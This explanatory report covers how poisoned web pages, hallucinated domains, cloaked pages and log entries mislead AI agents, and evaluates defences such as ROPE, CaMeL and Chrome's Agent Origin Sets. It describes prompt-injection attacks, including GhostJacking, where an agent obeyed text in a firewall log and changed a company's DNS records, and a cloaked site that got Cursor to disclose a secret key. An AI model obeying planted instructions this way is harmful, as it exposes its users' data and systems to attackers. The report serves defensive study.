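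Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 family models where to log in to 50 well-known brands, using ordinary phrasing such as a customer saying they had lost their bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft's numbers don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site that the brand doesn't own, because it counted distinct domains, not answers. If a model gave the correct address for a bank 20 times and a wrong one once, the two domains would count equally. The risk to a typical user was therefore probably well below 34%. The models also date from 2025, and an agent that looks up an address has less need to guess. Netcraft sells a service that takes down fraudulent sites, so it benefits from the more alarming reading.

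A much bigger test by Unit 42 used 685,339 questions about 913 brands. A separate AI system wrote the questions to provoke errors, for example by assuming that some service existed. Two small models released in 2025 answered with 2.1 million different web addresses, of which 37% led nowhere and another 0.6% were already known to be malicious. The two models often invented the same names, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess what to register.

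Unit 42's headline figure of about 250,000 invented domains that anyone could register is too high, according to its own breakdown. Most of the dead addresses were made-up pages or subdomains of real sites, where an outsider can't register anything. Only about 87,630 addresses were on domains that nobody owned, so at most that many domains could be registered.

Criminals have registered some of the web domains that AI models hallucinate. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) mentions two, which resembled the names of a national postal service and a bank. Unit 42 had predicted the domains 18 to 51 days before attackers used them. One attacker built a complete phishing site with the help of an AI coding assistant.

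It is less clear that the attackers got the idea for these names from a model. Phishers have long registered names that sound like a brand's, and the names a model generates will often seem plausible to them too. Unit 42 listed so many names that attackers would have registered some of them by chance. The source of the idea makes no difference to an agent, which reaches the criminal's site either way.

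### Pages that only agents see

A website can recognise many agents and send them a different page from the one people get. Spammers have long used this technique, called cloaking, to show search engines a respectable version of a site.

In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) explains that agents are easy to recognise because they tend to use the same few automation programs, run in data centres and behave unlike people. Some companies also publish the details that identify their agents. Google, OpenAI and others have started to send signed requests, which help both honest and dishonest sites recognise agents even more reliably.

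Zychlinski, who works for the software company JFrog, built a small documentation site on an internal server. People got a normal page, while agents got a version with instructions to prove their identity using a secret key stored on the user's machine. The coding agent Cursor disclosed the key with each of the three models he tried. He tested only this one site and did not report the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the trick can work but not how often.

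A certificate can't reveal cloaking because the server proves that it holds the domain's key during the handshake, before the agent requests a page. The server can then send one version to agents and another to humans, and TLS gives both correct integrity tags. CT logs contain certificates, not pages, and DNSSEC covers only the address. Signing pages wouldn't reveal cloaking either, since a site's owner can sign both versions.

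Cloaking also makes the counts above less reliable. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a site could show its injection only to particular agents and give Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. AIR tried to address this in its test of search services by fetching every page twice, once as an agent and once as a browser. This exposes a site that treats the two differently, but a site that recognised AIR's machines could still have escaped detection.

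### An attacker's text in a company's own logs

An agent can also read a stranger's words without visiting the web. Tenet Security demonstrated this at the hacker conference DEF CON on 9 August 2026 with an attack it calls GhostJacking. Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026), which summarises a VentureBeat story, describes how the attack works.

An attacker sends a company's website a request with instructions hidden in one of its fields. Cloudflare's firewall recognises the request as hostile, blocks it, and records it in the security log, including the attacker's text. Later, someone at the company asks a coding agent to go through the log. The agent reads the text and may follow it as instructions.

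In Tenet's tests, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in nine out of ten attempts, even with Cloudflare's recommended settings. For the live demonstration, Tenet used a Cursor agent with permission to change the company's Cloudflare settings. The agent altered one DNS record and added another, which could have diverted the company's web and email traffic.

Every connection in this chain was genuine. The log came from Cloudflare over TLS, and it accurately recorded text that someone had sent. But authenticating Cloudflare does not verify the people whose requests it records. The same is true of support tickets, error reports, calendar invitations and shared inboxes, where the tool belongs to the company but outsiders write much of the text.

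The result was a DNS hijack like those the espionage groups carried out with stolen passwords, and it didn't require an attack on DNS. Automatic DNSSEC signing wouldn't have stopped it either.

Tenet counted 48 organisations, including six in the Fortune 500, that it considered exposed because they had a similar setup. Le Fil IA mentions no real victims, but it does mention related attacks on Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect error reports and other technical data. In the Sentry case, a coding agent passed a forged error report to Sentry's own AI system, which produced a mistaken analysis. The attacker's claim then seemed to come from a trusted AI system, and other agents accepted the analysis.

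### Can these attacks be compared with tampering in transit?

None of these studies can show what share of the poisoned content that agents read was altered in transit and what share came from the site itself. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and AIR looked at the content of pages but didn't check whether each page was what its owner had sent. If a hijacker had sent Common Crawl a false page, they would have counted it as the site's own. A hijack that affected only part of the internet would probably have missed the crawler.

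The studies of hijacks have the opposite gap. Akiwate and colleagues looked for suspicious servers and certificates, not altered text. Comparing their 41 hijacked domains with the 285 hosts with injections in half of one Common Crawl snapshot would be meaningless, because the periods, methods and definitions differ. The study of 428 relays counted malicious relays, not altered pages, so it doesn't help either.

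Thousands of pages are known to contain text aimed at AI systems, while no hijack is known to have been used to mislead an agent. But planted text is much easier to find than a hijack, since anyone can search a public archive for it. A fair comparison would need a record of what many agents received and independent copies of what each site sent them.

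## Can an agent use verified origin to limit what poisoned content can do?

Authentication gives the agent's software a reliable label for who sent a page, though it doesn't establish whether the page is honest. An attacker can't change that label by rewording his text. A program outside the model can therefore base rules on the label, such as allowing payment only to an account number that came from a particular sender. ROPE, the defence that Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, works this way.

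### Integrity and authorisation

ROPE accepts a source only if nobody could have forged it (integrity) and the user chose it (authorisation). The signed advertisement mentioned earlier passes the integrity test but fails the authorisation test, so the agent may read it but mustn't take payment details from it. If the user has asked the agent to pay Alice's invoice, an unsigned email in Alice's name passes the authorisation test because the user chose Alice, but fails the integrity test because the user can't be sure that she wrote it.

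A designer who treats a valid certificate as permission to act has skipped the second test, and the fake documentation site would get through.

Ma and colleagues found three kinds of text that pass both tests, and call them trust anchors:

- the user's request, along with identity details that the platform keeps, such as the user's own email address
- content from an authenticated source that the user named in the request
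- the user's own records, such as the platform's log of past payments

ROPE treats everything else as untrusted. That includes an ordinary web page that arrived intact over HTTPS, because several people may have written parts of it.

### Paying Alice's invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that Alice emailed. A stranger has sent a message to the same inbox, claiming that Alice has changed banks and giving a different account number.

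ROPE needs some preparation for each set of tools. Someone lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, and marks the inputs that could do harm if an attacker chose them. For a payment tool, that is the recipient. Each of these sensitive inputs gets a default rule about where its value may come from. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft the list and then reviewed it themselves. The payment then goes as follows:

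1. A language model called the router reads the request, the list of sensitive inputs and the user's contact directory. It never reads the inbox, so the stranger's message can't influence it. It names Alice's address as a source for this task and keeps the default rule, which says that a recipient must appear in the request or in content from a named source.
2. The agent reads both messages. An ordinary program, the origin labeler, sorts them by the sender's address that the mail platform has verified. Alice's message counts as trusted. The stranger's doesn't, whatever name he signs it with.
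3. The stranger's message fools the agent, which tries to pay his account.
4. Another ordinary program, the verifier, searches the request and Alice's message for that account number. It finds the number in neither and blocks the payment. If the agent tries again with Alice's number, the payment goes through.

In symbols, the verifier allows a call to tool *f* only if

*x*ₚ ∈ Adm(*π*(*f*, *p*)) for every sensitive input *p*

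Here *x*ₚ is the value the agent wants to use, *π*(*f*, *p*) is the rule for that input in this task, and Adm is the set of values the rule accepts. The rule stays fixed during the task, but the set grows as the agent reads more of Alice's messages, so the agent can change its plan along the way. The value must also appear whole, so a trusted mention of notevil.com doesn't let the agent use evil.com.

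Different rules suit other inputs. One rule accepts only values from the request or the user's own records. Another blocks an irreversible action, such as deleting a code repository, unless the request names the target. A third allows any value and is used for inputs such as the wording of an email.

Ma and colleagues proved that a value found only in text an attacker could have written never reaches an input with an origin rule. They also proved that rewording untrusted text can't change the verifier's decision about a given value. Both proofs assume that the platform's sender labels are accurate. The first also assumes that the user's records stay uncontaminated and that the list of sensitive inputs is complete.

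ROPE's list for payments covers the recipient but not the amount, so a stranger might still persuade the agent to overpay Alice. If her emails contain several account numbers, he might also persuade it to choose the wrong one. If the invoice is an attached file, ROPE refuses even the genuine account number unless the platform can trace the file to Alice. The sender label also depends on DNS, where mail systems publish their signing keys, so an intruder who hijacked the DNS of Alice's domain could sign messages as her.

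### How well ROPE did in tests

AgentDyn is a set of 60 tasks involving code repositories, shopping and everyday errands. The agent often has to adjust its plan to what it finds during a task. Ma and colleagues combined these tasks with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. The completion figures below are for runs without an attack.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ROPE | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, ROPE |
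|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

Ma and colleagues stress that ROPE kept up to 84% of an undefended agent's completed tasks, but that figure is for GPT-4o, and the lowest, for Gemini-2.5-Flash, is 59%. This is a large loss, though the rival defences that stopped most attacks lost more. DRIFT, the best of these, holds the agent to a plan based on the request. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 18.3% of tasks and let 3.2% of attacks through.

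These models are old; GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases from a related benchmark against undefended agents. The attacks worked in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. ROPE would therefore have far fewer standard attacks to stop in a current agent. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that in large-scale testing, attacks tailored to the model have succeeded against every leading model tried.

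Ma and colleagues tested attacks that adapt. A program rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds, keeping whatever worked best against the defence. With Qwen3-235B, this raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. The rate against ROPE barely changed, as expected from the proof, because better wording doesn't change where an account number came from. Other attacks, which spread the malicious goal over several steps, worked up to 71% of the time on undefended agents and never against ROPE.

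ROPE did worse on AgentDojo, an older and simpler benchmark, where 3.7% to 4.6% of the standard attacks worked. Most of those succeeded through text that ROPE doesn't check.

Much of ROPE's usefulness also depends on having a strong router model that reads the request correctly. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the agents it was protecting. With three cheaper routers, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 20.0% to 23.3% of tasks, and up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Ignoring every router decision that loosened a default rule stopped all the attacks, but task completion fell to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

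### CaMeL tracks every value

CaMeL, an earlier defence from Google DeepMind, also records where values came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The second, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts particular values, such as a person's email address from a list of messages.

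An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the call. An instruction planted in the messages can't add a step to the program, but it can make the second model extract the wrong address, which the policy then has to catch. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this kind of tracking in a small formal language and proves that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted.

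CaMeL tracks a value through every calculation. ROPE only checks whether the final value appears in a trusted text, so it may refuse a value that the agent correctly worked out from trusted sources. CaMeL's weakness is that the first model must write the program before seeing any results. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models.

CaMeL would probably do better with current models than that result suggests. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving the planning model a description of what each tool returns. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

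### Chrome limits which sites its agent may use

Google's Chrome browser applies a coarser rule, to whole websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, in which a component decides which web origins (roughly, site addresses) are relevant to each task. The agent can only read pages from one set of origins, but can also click and type on pages from a second set. If an advertisement in a frame comes from an origin outside both sets, the browser doesn't show it to the model. Like ROPE's router, the component that chooses the origins doesn't see page content.

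Some checks don't use a model. The browser allows a web address that the model composes only if it is a known public one, because a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker. The browser also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks.

Google's first release was simpler and lacked the separate read-only set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. Chrome's agent still read frames from other origins. It refused to follow instructions on a page because of the model's training, which a better-written attack might overcome. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision holds up against malicious input. They recommend avoiding browsers with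 built-in agents for now.

### Models trained with origin labels

Developers can also give the label to the model itself. In *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026), the application marks each token with a number for its origin: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user's input and 3 for outside content.

In an ordinary language model, a score determines how strongly one token draws on another, and it depends only on the vectors that represent the two tokens. Zhang and colleagues add a term for their origins:

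*a*ᵢⱼ = *h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ / √*d* + *b*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the vectors, *d* is their length, and *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the origin numbers. Training makes *b*(1, 3) strongly negative, which weakens the influence of outside text on what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues report near-zero attack success on four test sets and say the model also resisted attackers who could inspect its weights.

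This partly provides the distinction between data and instructions that David C said language models lack. But the model only learns to respect the labels, so it isn't guaranteed to do so every time. All outside content also gets the same number, so the model can't use the labels to tell Alice's email from the stranger's.

The table compares the four designs. Chrome's row describes the full design, not the simpler first version.

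| Design | What ordinary software enforces | What a model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| ROPE | Sensitive inputs match a source that the rule accepts | Which sources the request names, which actions to take, and any free text |
| CaMeL | The agent follows the program, and each tool call satisfies the policy | What the program says, and which values to extract from untrusted text |
| Chrome's Agent Origin Sets | The agent reads and acts only on permitted origins | Which origins are relevant, and what to do there |
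| Origin-labelled model | Each token gets the right label | Whether to follow outside text anyway |

### When a source is compromised or shared

If someone breaks into Alice's mailbox and sends a false invoice from it, the message passes both of ROPE's tests. This is plausible, since the espionage groups described earlier used DNS hijacks to collect email passwords. A stricter rule could allow payments only to accounts in the user's own records. It would stop a thief who gave a new account number, but it would also block the first payment to any honest supplier.

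A trusted origin may also include text written by many people. Chrome can exclude an advertisement in a frame because the frame has its own origin, but a customer review is part of the shop's page and has the same origin as the rest of it. Parker lists user reviews among the places where planted instructions can appear. The imitation bank page on Google Sites would pose the same problem.

ROPE avoids this on the web by trusting no part of an ordinary page. It can trust individual fields when the platform separates them. In an order history, for example, it trusts the order number, which the platform created, but not the product description, which the seller wrote. Email is harder to divide this way. If Alice forwards a stranger's message, his text may also be attributed to her verified address.

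### Labels that get lost between agents

Developers often split a large task among several agents, and a label can disappear when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database.

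The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to a third agent, which sends notifications and treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's instructions. The third agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address.

Such failures were rare in their benchmark. On average, attacks worked in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. All the remaining attacks succeeded because a label was lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by splitting each message between agents into two parts. One part holds instructions and can't contain anything a tool returned. The other holds data with its labels attached, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees it. No attack worked after this change, which lowered task completion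 on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 points.

This fix relies on every agent's software to pass the tags on honestly. To handle dishonest agents, *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) has the software layer that runs the tools sign each label with a key the agents never see. In its tests, unsigned labels worked as well as signed ones within one system but failed after passing through a compromised relay. The layer also keeps its own record of where data came from, because a dishonest agent could present a valid label that belongs to other data. All tool calls have to go through this one layer, which would be hard to arrange for agents run by different companies.

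### False answers

A rule that applies to tool calls can't stop an agent from giving the user a false answer. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 standard attacks that beat ROPE on the two benchmarks. In 23, the agent recommended a hotel that the planted text promoted. In another 21, it put the attacker's content into something it was allowed to send, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on content that an attacker could write.

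An attacker can cause a false answer without planting an instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe an attack in which a user visits a fake bank site with a browser agent that remembers past chats. Weeks later, the user asks for the bank's phone number, and the agent gives the one from the fake site. They didn't carry out this attack, but they found that three of the browsers mixed facts from different sites in their memory. They recommend that browsers record where each piece of information came from. An agent could then show the source next to the phone number, though the user would still have to notice that it was the wrong site.

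### Tasks that depend on a stranger's page

Some tasks require the agent to act on text that nobody has authenticated. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to get an electricity bill from a website and pay it, following the instructions on the bill. In a run with no attack, the agent downloads the bill and finds the account number, but ROPE blocks the payment because the number appears only in a file that an attacker could have written.

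When ROPE interfered with legitimate work, it was usually because the correct value came only from untrusted content. This was the case in 83 of the 96 failed runs without an attack in which ROPE blocked something. A check based on origin can't avoid this problem, because a genuine account number and a false one would arrive by the same route.

The coding agent that installs a library has the same problem if the package name appears only on the documentation page. ROPE could refuse the installation, or the router could lift the restriction and let any package through. The developer could put the package name in the request, but would first have to find the right name.

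Ma and colleagues suggest that verified signatures could let ROPE accept more sources, provided the user authorises them. If the maintainers signed their installation page and the developer named the maintainers in the request, the verifier could accept the package name from that page and reject one from anywhere else. That would also give maintainers a reason to sign. Until pages are signed, the agent can ask the developer to approve each package, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people who see many such prompts stop paying attention to them.
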